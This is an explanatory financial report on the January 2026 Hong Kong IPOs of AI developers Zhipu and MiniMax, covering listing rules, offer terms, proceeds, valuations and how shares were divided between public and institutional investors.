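# The Zhipu and MiniMax Hong Kong IPOs of January 2026: offering terms, oversubscription and first-day trading

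## The two companies and how a Hong Kong share offering works

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. In January 2026 each company held an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Zhipu's shares began trading on January 8 under the stock code 2513, and MiniMax's on January 9 under the code 0100. Zhipu's shares closed their first day about 13% above the company's IPO price, and MiniMax's closed theirs about 109% above its IPO price.

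Zhipu and MiniMax both had losses far larger than their revenue, and both listed under the same special chapter of the exchange's rules. Each sold a stake of less than 10% at a price that valued the whole company at around HK$50 billion. They differed in their customers, the legal form of their shares and several terms of the sale.

### What the companies sell and who backed them

Zhipu, legally named Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. It builds the GLM family of models, mainly for organisations. *IPO Detail*, a digest of the prospectus by the Hong Kong financial site etnet, counts more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025. It ranks Zhipu first among China's independent developers of general-purpose models and second among all developers, with 6.6% of the market by 2024 revenue. Zawya's *Knowledge Atlas Technology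 JSC Ltd* divides the business into on-premise deployment, in which Zhipu tailors a model and runs it on the customer's own machines, and cloud-based deployment, in which customers use the model over a network.

Yan Junjie, a former executive of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded MiniMax. The company earns most of its money from apps. Overseas customers supplied 73.1% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). MiniMax's list of main products includes an assistant also called MiniMax, the video generator Hailuo AI, MiniMax Audio, the character-chat app Talkie (Xingye in China) and an Open Platform for businesses and developers. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are suing MiniMax in California over film characters that users generate with Hailuo AI.

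The two prospectuses cover different periods and use different currencies. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan and a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, or about US$27 million and US$328 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax had revenue of US$53.4 million and a net loss of US$512 million in the first nine months. Their average monthly losses were similar, at about US$55 million for Zhipu and US$57 million for MiniMax. Average monthly revenue was about US$4.4 million for Zhipu and US$5.9 million for MiniMax.

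The losses came from both spending and accounting rules. Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the half-year, more than eight times its revenue, and 1.15 billion of that went on computing services. Part of MiniMax's loss involved no spending. Its early investors held convertible preferred shares, which accounting standards treat as debt. When the company's value rose, the debt grew, and MiniMax had to book the increase as a loss. Digital Today (2026) reports that MiniMax gave this as the reason its 2025 loss reached US$1.87 billion, four times the loss of 2024. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing, which removed the debt.

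Investors in January also had outdated sales figures for Zhipu, which didn't publish its 2025 full-year revenue until March. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026) puts that revenue at 724.3 million yuan. Subtracting the first half leaves about 533 million for the second, nearly three times as much.

Zhipu had privately raised more than 8.36 billion yuan over eight rounds, from investors that included the delivery company Meituan, the payments company Ant Group and the venture firms Legend Capital and Qiming. MiniMax had raised about US$1.56 billion over seven private rounds. Caixin Global reports that Alibaba owns 12.52% of MiniMax, Tencent 2.37% and the game maker miHoYo 4.24%. The miHoYo figure looks too low, because MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026), an exchange filing from March, lists miHoYo's stake as 17.9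 million shares, or 5.72%.

### Chapter 18C

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax could pass any of the three financial tests in Rule 8.05 of the Listing Rules, the ordinary route to a Hong Kong listing. One test requires a record of profits. The other two instead require revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest financial year.

Chapter 18C, which the exchange added in 2023, offers another route for what it calls specialist technology companies, in fields such as AI. Instead of requiring profits, it sets conditions on expected market value, research spending and earlier investment by experienced outside investors. MiniMax met the last condition with investments from miHoYo and the venture firm IDG. *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026), by Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised the underwriters, values Zhipu at about HK$51 billion at the IPO price, enough to meet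 the condition on market value. A developer that spends on research for years ahead of its sales can therefore sell shares to the public while it is still losing money.

The chapter divides companies into two grades. A Commercial Company needs annual revenue of at least HK$250 million; a company below that is a Pre-Commercial Company and must warn investors of a higher risk of failure. Zhipu qualified as a Commercial Company with 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, roughly HK$335 million. MiniMax's 2024 revenue was US$30.5 million, according to Yicai's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (2025). At 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, that is HK$238 million, about 5% below the threshold. MiniMax met the threshold with its 2025 results, and the exchange moved it to the higher grade in March 2026.

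Exchange filings confirm that both companies used the Chapter 18C route. On the cover of the document it published before its offering, MiniMax describes itself as a Specialist Technology Company under that chapter and warns of volatile prices and inflated valuations because such companies are hard to value. Zhipu's formal notice of December 30, 2025, issued under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology and titled *全球發售* ("Global Offering"), applies Rule 18C.09, the chapter's rule on dividing shares between the public and institutions.

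### H shares and Class A shares

Zhipu sold H shares, which are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China that trade in Hong Kong. Zhipu's have a face value of 0.10 yuan each but are priced in Hong Kong dollars. A mainland company can also have shares that do not trade in Hong Kong. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) lists 215.7 million H shares. Dividing etnet's market value of HK$51.16 billion by the IPO price of HK$116.20 gives about 440 million shares in total, so only about half of the company's shares could trade in Hong Kong, even before any restriction on selling.

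Caixin Global reports that Zhipu began preparing a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market in April 2025 and turned to Hong Kong after the mainland securities regulator gave no response. The company revived the Shanghai plan in June 2026. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *建議A股發行並在科創板上市及其他附加決議案* (2026), it proposed issuing A shares, which trade on the mainland, alongside its H shares and changing its name to Z.AI Co., Ltd.

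MiniMax sold Class A shares of MiniMax Group Inc., a holding company incorporated in the Cayman Islands in June 2021 that owns operating companies in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It has weighted voting rights, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others. *Definitions*, a chapter of MiniMax's pre-listing document, gives each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten. Yan and his co-founder Yun Yeyi hold the Class B shares. On five reserved matters every share has one vote:

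- changes to the company's constitution
- changes to the rights of a class of shares
- the appointment or removal of independent directors
- the appointment or removal of auditors
- voluntary liquidation

In a March 2026 filing, MiniMax reported 232,532,774 Class A shares and 81,102,534 Class B shares. The Class B shares made up 25.9% of the total, but with ten votes each they carried about 811 million of 1,044 million votes, or 77.7%. IPO investors in MiniMax therefore got a claim on any profits but very little voting power. Zhipu has no shares with extra votes. Its founders and their holding companies, who have agreed to vote together, kept about 30% of the shares after the offering.

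The stock's short name showed these features. HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* first gave the name as MINIMAX-WP, with W for weighted voting and P for Pre-Commercial. The P was removed on March 18, 2026.

### The offering, step by step

A company first applies to the exchange through one or more sponsors, the banks responsible for checking its application. A committee of the exchange holds a hearing on the application, and the company then publishes a near-final document with the price and share numbers blacked out. MiniMax passed its hearing on December 17 and published its document on December 21. On December 19, Knowledge Atlas Technology named the five banks coordinating Zhipu's share sale, including China International Capital Corporation (CICC), the sole sponsor. It also said in the announcement that it would not offer shares to the public until it had registered a prospectus.

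The prospectus, the legal offer document, describes the global offering, which is the whole sale of new shares and has two parts. The Hong Kong public offering, often called the retail tranche, is open to any investor in Hong Kong. The international offering is sold to institutions and other professional investors through the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares and commit to buying any left unsold. Investors in both parts pay the same offer price, which is the price per share before fees. Both companies initially set aside about 5% of the shares on offer for the Hong Kong public offering.

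Public investors then apply online or through a broker, in multiples of the board lot, the smallest number of shares that can be applied for or traded in the normal way. Zhipu's board lot was 100 shares and cost HK$11,737.19 with fees. MiniMax's was 20 shares and cost HK$3,333.28 at the top of its price range. The subscription multiple measures demand for each part of the offering. It is the number of shares applied for divided by the number initially available in that part. If the public multiple passes set thresholds, a clawback moves shares from the international offering to the public one.

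Meanwhile, the underwriters collect orders from institutions. Some buyers, called cornerstone investors, have already agreed to buy at the offer price. They are named in the prospectus and accept a lock-up, a period after listing in which they may not sell their shares. Under its formal notice, MiniMax could sell to large American institutions through Rule 144A, an exemption from US registration. Zhipu's notice excluded all American investors and referred to the US rule, in force since January 2025, that restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology.

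Zhipu gave a single offer price in its prospectus, while MiniMax gave a range of HK$151 to HK$165. MiniMax had to agree the final price with its banks by noon on January 7 or abandon the sale. It also had an offer size adjustment option, which allowed it to enlarge the offering before listing if demand was strong. Zhipu's notice contains no such option.

Allotment is the division of the shares among those who applied for them. Each company promised to publish the results, along with the level of demand in both parts of the offering, by 11 p.m. the day before trading began. The sale was still not final then, because the banks could withdraw on stated grounds until 8 a.m. on the listing day.

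Trading starts at 9 a.m. Only the free float, the shares that can be traded on a given day, is available, and lock-ups make it much smaller than the total number of shares. Two arrangements affect the price in the first weeks. The over-allotment option, or greenshoe, lets the underwriters require the company to issue up to 15% more shares at the offer price. The stabilizing manager, CICC in both offerings, is the underwriter allowed to support the share price for a limited time after listing. The usual measure of how an IPO went is the first-day gain, the percentage change from the offer price to the closing price on the first trading day.

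The formal notices set these dates, all in Hong Kong time:

| Step | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus published; public applications open at 9 a.m. | Tuesday, December 30, 2025 | Wednesday, December 31, 2025 |
| Public applications close at noon | Monday, January 5, 2026 | Tuesday, January 6, 2026 |
| Offer price settled | Fixed in the prospectus | By noon on Wednesday, January 7 |
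| Allotment results published by 11 p.m. | Wednesday, January 7 | Thursday, January 8 |
| Last day for sending refunds | Thursday, January 8 | Friday, January 9 |
| Trading begins at 9 a.m. | Thursday, January 8 | Friday, January 9 |
| Last day for price support | Wednesday, February 4 | Thursday, February 5 |

MiniMax's public applications closed, and its price deadline passed, before Zhipu's shares had traded, so Zhipu's first day could not influence MiniMax's offer price or the number of shares the public applied for. It could influence what people paid for MiniMax in the market when trading began a day later, on January 9. The overlap between the offerings also made it harder to use the same cash for both. An investor who had paid in full for Zhipu shares through the online form might wait until January 8 for a refund, two days after MiniMax had stopped taking applications.

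## Offer price, number of shares and money raised

Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares at almost the same valuation. Zhipu offered its shares at a fixed price of HK$116.20, while MiniMax set a range of HK$151 to HK$165 and chose the top price.

### A single price and a price range

A price range lets the underwriting banks find out what investors will pay before the company commits to a price. While the offering is open, the banks ask institutions how many shares they want. An institution can set a limit, such as 100,000 shares at no more than HK$155. The banks then add up the orders to find the demand at each price. If the orders at HK$165 cover the shares several times over, the company can charge HK$165. If there is too little demand above HK$155, it can settle on that price and still sell all the shares.

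MiniMax had promised not to charge more than HK$165, so an institution willing to pay HK$200 had no reason to say so. The orders could show that demand at HK$165 exceeded supply, but not how much higher the price could have gone. The top of the range was only HK$14, or 9%, above the bottom, a difference of about HK$409 million on the 29.2 million shares that MiniMax sold at its listing.

Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported on January 5 that MiniMax had told investors it would price its shares at HK$165 and stop taking institutional orders a day early. Public applications stayed open until noon on January 6, so the public could still apply after the likely price had been reported.

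Those public applicants had no say in the price. They could be asked to pay HK$165 a share in advance, with a refund if the final price was lower. Under MiniMax's launch terms, the banks could choose to move extra shares to the public if institutions left some of theirs unsold, or if public demand was less than ten times the shares available. If they did, the exchange's guidance required them to set the price at HK$151, the bottom of the range.

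Zhipu fixed its price in advance, so it could not charge more if orders were strong. The lead bank could, with the company's consent, reduce the price or the number of shares until the morning of January 5, the last day for public applications, but the terms gave it no right to raise either. With a fixed price, applicants knew what a share would cost, and the company could estimate its proceeds from one price.

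Zhipu may also have had less to learn from an order book. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that 11 cornerstone investors took nearly 70% of the shares on offer. They committed before the public sale opened, so Zhipu had probably already tested the price with its largest buyers.

### The option to enlarge the offering

MiniMax could also change the number of shares. Its offer size adjustment option worked as follows:

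1. On December 31, MiniMax offered 25,389,220 shares.
2. It planned to give the international underwriters an option on up to 3,808,380 more at the offer price. That is 15% of the original number, rounded down to a whole number of 20-share board lots.
3. The coordinating banks could use the option at their own discretion until January 7, the second business day before the listing. It then lapsed.
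4. The banks used it in full, which brought the offering to 25,389,220 + 3,808,380 = 29,197,600 shares.

The option could be used until the deadline for agreeing the price, so the banks could see the institutional orders before deciding on the size of the offering. The price was capped at HK$165, but the company could still raise more by selling more shares. The additional shares brought in HK$628 million before costs, more than the difference in proceeds between the top and bottom of the price range. They also diluted existing shareholders, whose stakes each became about 1.2% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

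The over-allotment option is a separate right, which the underwriters can use only once trading has begun. MiniMax's over-allotment option covered 15% of the offering after any enlargement, so its maximum rose from 3,808,380 shares to 4,379,640. The banks used both options in full, and MiniMax sold 33,577,240 shares, 32% more than it had first offered. Zhipu had only the over-allotment option, so its offering could grow by no more than 15%.

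### Gross and net proceeds

Gross proceeds are the number of shares sold multiplied by the offer price:

- Zhipu: 37,419,500 × HK$116.20 = HK$4,348.1 million
- MiniMax: 29,197,600 × HK$165 = HK$4,817.6 million

Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised the company on its listing. MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion, according to Maples Group, a law firm that advised MiniMax.

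The sums come to US$558 million for Zhipu and US$619 million for MiniMax at 7.786 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, the rate implied by Baker McKenzie's valuation of Zhipu. China Daily (2026) also gives US$558 million for Zhipu, but other figures differ slightly because of exchange rates and rounding. Baker McKenzie gives about US$560 million. Mo and Chen's Reuters report from the end of March, *Zhipu accelerates pivot to domestic chips amid AI boom in China*, converts HK$4.35 billion to US$554.9 million, which implies a rate of about 7.84.

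Net proceeds are what a company keeps after paying the underwriters, lawyers, accountants and other costs of the sale. Before the offering, Zhipu estimated net proceeds of HK$4,173.4 million, which is HK$174.7 million, or 4.0%, less than the gross amount. About HK$130.4 million of the difference was for underwriting, and the other HK$44.3 million was for advisers and other expenses. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports net proceeds of HK$4,596.1 million, so the company's costs were about HK$221.5 million, or 4.6% of the gross amount.

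MiniMax's higher percentage seems to come mainly from its underwriting fees. The costs of issuing the over-allotment shares give a rough measure of these fees, because a company has already paid for most of the legal and accounting work by then. These costs took about 3.5% of the money from MiniMax's over-allotment shares and 3.0% of the money from Zhipu's. If MiniMax also paid 3.5% on the main offering, its underwriting fees were about HK$169 million and its other costs were about HK$52 million, close to Zhipu's HK$44 million.

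The over-allotment shares also account for most of the larger published totals. Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's legal entity, announced on February 4 that the underwriters had taken all 5,612,900 of its over-allotment shares, which added about HK$632.6 million after costs. MiniMax's underwriters took all 4,379,640 of its over-allotment shares on January 9, which added HK$697.29 million after costs. The table shows how the totals grew, with money in millions of Hong Kong dollars.

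| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares first offered | 37,419,500 | 25,389,220 |
| Added by the offer size adjustment option | None | 3,808,380 |
| Shares sold at listing | 37,419,500 | 29,197,600 |
| Gross proceeds at listing | 4,348.1 | 4,817.6 |
| Net proceeds at listing | 4,173.4 | 4,596.1 |
| Over-allotment shares | 5,612,900 | 4,379,640 |
| Final number of shares sold | 43,032,400 | 33,577,240 |
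| Final gross proceeds | 5,000.4 | 5,540.2 |
| Final net proceeds | 4,806.0 | 5,293.4 |
| Costs as a share of final gross proceeds | 3.9% | 4.5% |

HK$4.35 billion and HK$5.0 billion are both correct totals for Zhipu, because the first excludes the over-allotment shares and the second includes them. Caixin's headline figure of US$640 million is the larger total in US dollars.

Jiemian's *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering* puts MiniMax's proceeds at HK$3.83 billion to HK$4.19 billion, which is the original 25.4 million shares multiplied by the bottom and top of the price range. Enlarging the offering increased the total to HK$4.82 billion, and the over-allotment shares brought it to HK$5.54 billion, about 45% more than MiniMax would have raised by selling only the original shares at HK$151.

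### What the prices implied about company value

Multiplying the offer price by all the shares in existence, including those that were not for sale, gives the value of the whole company. At listing, before the over-allotment shares, the values were:

- Zhipu: 440,230,190 × HK$116.20 = HK$51.15 billion
- MiniMax: 309,255,668 × HK$165 = HK$51.03 billion

The MiniMax share count comes from subtracting the 4,379,640 over-allotment shares from the 313,635,308 in its annual report.

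The two values are within 0.3% of each other. MiniMax's shares cost more only because the company had fewer of them. Zhipu had split each of its shares into ten just before listing. Without the split, each Zhipu share would have cost HK$1,162, and Zhipu's value would have been the same.

MiniMax began its sale with a lower valuation than Zhipu. etnet gives a value of HK$46.12 billion to HK$50.40 billion across the price range, compared with HK$51.15 billion for Zhipu. The extra shares from the offer size adjustment option closed most of the gap between the top of that range and Zhipu's valuation. Caixin's figure of HK$51.8 billion for Zhipu includes the over-allotment shares, although it appears beside the original count of 37.42 million new shares. With its own over-allotment shares included, MiniMax was worth HK$51.75 billion.

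These valuations apply the price paid for a small fraction of each company's shares to all of them. The new shares made up 8.5% of Zhipu's shares at listing and 9.4% of MiniMax's. With the over-allotment shares, the proportions rose to 9.65% and 10.7%.

Company value divided by annual revenue is a common measure of how expensive an unprofitable company is. For Zhipu and MiniMax, this ratio depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The table uses the values at listing and converts revenue at 0.903 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar and 7.786 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar.

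| Revenue used | Zhipu: value divided by revenue | MiniMax: value divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full year 2024 | 148 | 215 |
| Latest period in the prospectus, scaled up to 12 months | 121 | 92 |
| Full year 2025, published after the IPO | 64 | 83 |

MiniMax was much more expensive than Zhipu relative to 2024 revenue, but Zhipu looked more expensive on the newest figures available in January. The second comparison is unfair to Zhipu because it doubles revenue for the first half of 2025, which was likely to understate the full year. In 2024, Zhipu earned only 45 million of its 312 million yuan in revenue in the first six months. Using its revenue for the 12 months to June 2025, about 458 million yuan, lowers its revenue multiple to 101. The full-year 2025 results, which IPO investors didn't have, made Zhipu the cheaper of the two.

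Even the lowest of these multiples needed rapid growth to justify it, and MiniMax's revenue has since grown rapidly. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of US$116.6 million, almost four times that of the same period of 2025 and more than its revenue for all of that year. The offer price valued MiniMax at about 28 times this revenue on an annualized basis. The company still lost US$358 million in the half-year.

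Net assets, meaning what a company owns minus what it owes, accounted for only a small part of either offer price, and the rest reflected investors' expectations of future business. Zhipu estimated that it would have HK$17.85 of net tangible assets per share after the offering, about 15% of what investors paid. For MiniMax, etnet lists HK$39.08 of net assets per share at the top of the price range, or about 24% of that price. Both estimates include the money raised in the IPO.

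### What the companies planned to do with the money

Both companies allocated 70% of their net proceeds to developing their main AI models. Zhipu planned to spend that 70% between 2026 and 2028, according to Caixin. It later said it would divide the over-allotment money in the same proportions. MiniMax expects to spend all of its proceeds before the end of 2030. The amounts below are in millions of Hong Kong dollars and include the over-allotment money.

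| Purpose | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development of main models | 3,364 (70%) | 3,705 (70%) |
| Cloud platform (Zhipu) or AI products (MiniMax) | 481 (10%) | 1,059 (20%) |
| Business partners and strategic investments | 481 (10%) | None |
| Working capital and general purposes | 481 (10%) | 529 (10%) |

MiniMax's plan is more detailed. The company plans to spend half the money, HK$2,647 million, on the computing infrastructure behind its model research. A quarter, about US$170 million, is for staff, split between model development and products. That is twice what the company paid its entire workforce in 2025. It had 415 full-time employees at the end of that year.

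Some of the roughly US$340 million of IPO money set aside for infrastructure may go to Alibaba, a MiniMax shareholder. MiniMax has an agreement to buy cloud services from an Alibaba subsidiary, with spending limits of US$115 million for 2026, US$125 million for 2027 and US$135 million for 2028. The limits total US$375 million, slightly more than the infrastructure money, but MiniMax can spend less or pay from other funds.

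The proceeds were modest relative to the companies' spending. Zhipu used an average of 327.3 million yuan of cash a month in the first half of 2025. It calculated that, at that rate, the cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit it had at the end of October would last 27.3 months. With all the net proceeds it expected at listing, its funds would last 38.9 months, less than a year longer. The over-allotment money added a little under two months more.

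MiniMax's proceeds would last longer. The company reserved 90% of them, about US$612 million, for models and products. That would cover 2.4 years of research and development at the 2025 rate of US$252.8 million a year. To make the money last until the end of 2030, MiniMax will have to pay for much of its research from other sources.

Linklaters (2026) reports that Zhipu raised about HK$31.41 billion in July 2026, about six months after its listing, through a placing (a sale of new shares to selected investors). This was more than six times the gross proceeds of its IPO, including those from the over-allotment shares.

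## How shares were divided between the public and institutions

Zhipu and MiniMax each initially reserved 5% of their IPO shares for the public. Heavy demand then triggered the largest clawback (a transfer of shares from institutions to the public) in the rules for their type of company. Public investors ended up with 20% of the shares Zhipu sold at its listing and 17.4% of those MiniMax sold. MiniMax's percentage was lower because it enlarged its offering and sold the extra shares to institutions.

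### The clawback rule in Chapter 18C

Practice Note 18 of the Listing Rules governs the division of shares in most Hong Kong offerings. For specialist technology companies, Rule 18C.09 replaces its formula. HKEX (2023), the company that runs the exchange, published the text when it adopted the chapter. The public must receive at least:

- 5% of the offering at the start
- 10% if the public applies for at least 10 times, but less than 50 times, the initial number of public shares
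- 20% if the public applies for 50 times the initial number or more

The test counts all the shares applied for, not just the excess over supply. A company selling 100 million shares would initially set aside 5 million for the public. Applications for 50 million would raise that to 10 million, and applications for 250 million or more would raise it to 20 million.

A second rule, 18C.08, requires at least half of the offering, not counting over-allotment shares, to go to what the exchange calls independent price setting investors. These are professional institutions, or other investors with at least HK$1 billion in funds or investments. Existing shareholders and their close associates don't count. With half the shares reserved for this group and 20% going to the public, 30% is left for everyone else.

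### The choice open to other companies

Other companies have had a choice of two methods since new HKEX (2025) rules took effect on August 4, 2025. Mechanism A is a clawback with higher steps than Chapter 18C's. Under Mechanism B, the company fixes the public portion in advance at between 10% and 60%, with no clawback. The table compares the public's portion under each method, using figures from the HKEX (2025) consultation conclusions.

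| Shares applied for, as a multiple of the initial public shares | Chapter 18C | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 10 | 5% | 5% | 10% to 60%, fixed in advance |
| 10 to less than 15 | 10% | 5% | Same |
| 15 to less than 50 | 10% | 15% | Same |
| 50 to less than 100 | 20% | 25% | Same |
| 100 or more | 20% | 35% | Same |

The exchange had originally proposed using the Chapter 18C steps, which stop at 20%, for Mechanism A too. This would have been a steep cut from the old rules for ordinary companies, which started at 10% and rose as high as 50%, and many retail investors and brokers objected. The exchange then raised Mechanism A's top step to 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%. It kept the 20% maximum for specialist technology companies and did not let them use Mechanism B.

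Zhipu and MiniMax therefore had to use a formula that gave the public less than Mechanism A would have at the same level of demand. Mechanism A would have given Zhipu's public investors 35% of the shares, or about 13.1 million, instead of 7.5 million. Mechanism B would have allowed Zhipu to give them as little as 10%, or 3.7 million.

### Zhipu: from 5% to 20%

Zhipu's allotment results, which Knowledge Atlas Technology published on January 7, allow each step to be checked:

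1. Five per cent of 37,419,500 shares is 1,870,975. Rounded up to a whole number of 100-share board lots, this gives the initial public portion of 1,871,000.
2. The 20% step required applications for 50 × 1,871,000 = 93.55 million shares, worth about HK$10.9 billion at the offer price. The public applied for 1,159 times the initial number, more than 20 times what was needed.
3. Twenty per cent of 37,419,500 is 7,483,900, the final public portion.
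4. The clawback therefore moved 7,483,900 − 1,871,000 = 5,612,900 shares. The international offering fell from 35,548,500 to 29,935,600.

Zhipu initially allocated 1,871,000 shares, or 5% of the offering, to the public, according to its prospectus, which was issued under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Some press reports mistakenly gave the figure as 10%, perhaps because the public portion started at 10% under the old rules for ordinary companies.

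The clawback moved 5,612,900 shares from institutions to the public, raising the public's portion of Zhipu's offering from 5% to 20%. The over-allotment option was separate but covered the same number of shares, because its limit was also 15% of the offering. The banks allotted the over-allotment shares to institutions along with the rest of the international offering. Institutions were therefore allotted 29,935,600 + 5,612,900 = 35,548,500 shares in all, the same number they had been offered before the clawback.

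### MiniMax: why the public got 17.4%

MiniMax initially set aside for the public 1,269,480 of the 25,389,220 shares in its offering, again 5%. Demand was far above 50 times that number, so the clawback quadrupled the public portion to 5,077,920 shares, or 20% of the original offering.

By then the offer size adjustment option had enlarged the offering to 29,197,600 shares. In its formal notice, MiniMax made only the international part subject to this option and planned to grant it to the international underwriters. The public number stayed at 5,077,920 while the total grew:

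- Share of the original offering: 5,077,920 ÷ 25,389,220 = 20.0%
- Share of the enlarged offering: 5,077,920 ÷ 29,197,600 = 17.4%

MiniMax's terms used 20 per cent of the original number of shares. Twenty per cent of the enlarged offering would have been 5,839,520 shares, or 761,600 more. Those additional shares were worth about HK$126 million at the offer price. Rule 18C.09 refers only to "the shares offered in the initial public offering" and does not specify what happens if a company adds shares after launch.

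The clawback moved 3,808,440 MiniMax shares from institutions to the public, but the option to enlarge the offering gave institutions another 3,808,380. They ended with 24,119,680 shares, 60 fewer than at the start. In effect, the public's extra shares came from MiniMax issuing more stock.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial public shares | 1,871,000 (5.0%) | 1,269,480 (5.0%) |
| Initial international shares | 35,548,500 (95.0%) | 24,119,740 (95.0%) |
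| Moved to the public by the clawback | 5,612,900 | 3,808,440 |
| Added to the international offering before listing | None | 3,808,380 |
| Public shares at listing | 7,483,900 (20.0%) | 5,077,920 (17.4%) |
| International shares at listing | 29,935,600 (80.0%) | 24,119,680 (82.6%) |
| Public portion after the over-allotment shares | 17.4% | 15.1% |

The over-allotment shares were also part of the international offering, so they reduced the public's percentage again without changing its number of shares. The two public portions were similar in value, at HK$870 million for Zhipu and HK$838 million for MiniMax.

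### The discretionary reallocation

The clawback is compulsory once public demand reaches a threshold. Separately, MiniMax's banks could choose to transfer shares to the public portion, at the lowest price in the range, if institutions left shares unsold or the public portion was less than 10 times subscribed. That transfer could have raised the public portion to at most 2,538,960 shares, twice the initial 1,269,480 and about 10% of the original offering.

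These limits date from 2018. HKEX introduced the cap to stop companies from selling the public shares that institutions had refused. Suppose institutions want only 70% of a company's shares at the top price. Without a limit, the company could charge that price and pass the unsold shares to public applicants. With the cap and the price condition, it can pass on only a small number and must charge its lowest price.

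Neither situation arose at MiniMax. Institutional demand was strong enough for the banks to enlarge the offering at the top of the price range, and the public applied for far more than 10 times the shares initially set aside for it. The clawback applied instead. Because it has no price condition, MiniMax could give the public twice as many shares as the discretionary cap allowed and still charge HK$165 a share.

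In the 2025 consultation, 85% of the organisations that responded wanted to keep the cap, but only 32% of the individuals did. Opponents said it kept public investors out of an offering when weak institutional demand left shares available. HKEX kept the cap, reasoning that public investors most need protection from shares that institutions don't want at a given price.

### The argument over the public's portion

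HKEX argued for a small public portion because specialist technology companies are hard to value. It divides investors into price makers, who research a company and negotiate the price, and price takers, who accept the price on offer. Research is expensive, and an institution has less reason to do it if a clawback may take away most of the shares it hoped to buy. HKEX therefore wanted to leave enough shares for the price makers.

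It also argued that strong public demand can push the offer price towards the top of its range, even when that demand reflects market mood more than research, and that public investors could then overpay. Supporters added that many ordinary people own shares through pension and other funds, so an allotment to institutions can also benefit small savers.

When HKEX consulted on the Chapter 18C formula, 49 of the 60 respondents who commented supported a special allocation rule. Some wanted lower steps of 5%, 7.5% and 10%, in line with the exemptions the exchange often gave to very large offerings. Others wanted the two higher steps to be 15% and 30%. HKEX said it had chosen rates above those exemptions because it expected specialist technology companies to attract more retail demand. It said even higher rates would leave too little for institutions.

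Opinion was much more divided in 2025, when the exchange proposed similar limits for all companies. Of the organisations that answered, 61% supported smaller public allocations, compared with 8% of the 1,124 individuals. The critics made three main points about prices and trading:

- Public demand is itself evidence of what a share is worth, so retail investors are not merely price takers.
- A large clawback can help the share price after listing, because institutions that received too few shares may buy more in the market.
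- Retail investors trade often and make it easier to buy and sell. If a few institutions hold most of the shares, they may sell soon after the listing and cause large price swings.

There was less disagreement about specialist technology companies. Among supporters of the reform who answered the question, 84% of the 45 organisations and 79% of the 43 individuals agreed that these companies should have to use the clawback designed for them. A few respondents wanted to let these companies choose Mechanism B, because Rule 18C.08 already guaranteed half the shares to independent investors.

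The Zhipu and MiniMax IPOs are only a weak test of the claim that public demand inflates prices, because Zhipu had fixed its price in advance and MiniMax's could rise by at most 9%.

Zhipu's allotments show a limit to the argument about price makers, because holding down the public portion did little to help institutions that waited for the public sale before placing an order. The 2025 reform requires companies to keep at least 40% of the shares they offer for institutions that order during the offering, not for cornerstone investors. HKEX exempted specialist technology companies such as Zhipu because they already had to meet the 50% rule, and cornerstone investors can count toward that. Cornerstone investors took 68.6% of Zhipu's offering and the public took 20%, which left 11.4%, or 4.25 million shares, for other institutions before the over-allotment shares.

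Under the 50% rule, independent investors had to receive at least 18,709,750 shares, half of Zhipu's offering. Close associates of existing shareholders, who don't count as independent, received 12,817,800 of the 29,935,600 international shares. That left at most 17,117,800 for independent investors, or 45.7% of the offering. Zhipu's directors and coordinating banks nevertheless confirmed that the company had complied with the rule.

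The over-allotment shares probably explain the difference. The 25 largest institutional buyers were allotted 31.2 million shares, more than the international offering, so their allotments must have included some of the 5,612,900 over-allotment shares. Adding all 5,612,900 raises the maximum for independent investors to 22,730,700, or 60.7% of the original offering. If so, Zhipu met the requirement by counting the over-allotment shares that independent investors received, while measuring the required half against the original offering.

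## Public applications and the odds of receiving shares

Public investors applied for about HK$252 billion of Zhipu shares and HK$385 billion of MiniMax shares. Even after the clawback, the public portion of each offering was worth less than HK$1 billion. Three-quarters of Zhipu's applicants received nothing. An investor who applied for the smallest permitted amount had a 5% chance of getting shares in Zhipu and a 2.81% chance in MiniMax.

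### What the multiples measure

Knowledge Atlas Technology reported in its allotment results that Zhipu's public offering was subscribed 1,159.46 times. MiniMax's was subscribed 1,837.17 times, according to etnet. Since etnet's Zhipu figure matches the company's own to two decimal places, there is good reason to trust its MiniMax figure as well.

Multiplying each figure by the number of shares first set aside for the public gives the size of the orders:

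| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial public shares | 1,871,000 | 1,269,480 |
| Subscription multiple | 1,159.46 | 1,837.17 |
| Shares applied for | 2,169 million | 2,332 million |
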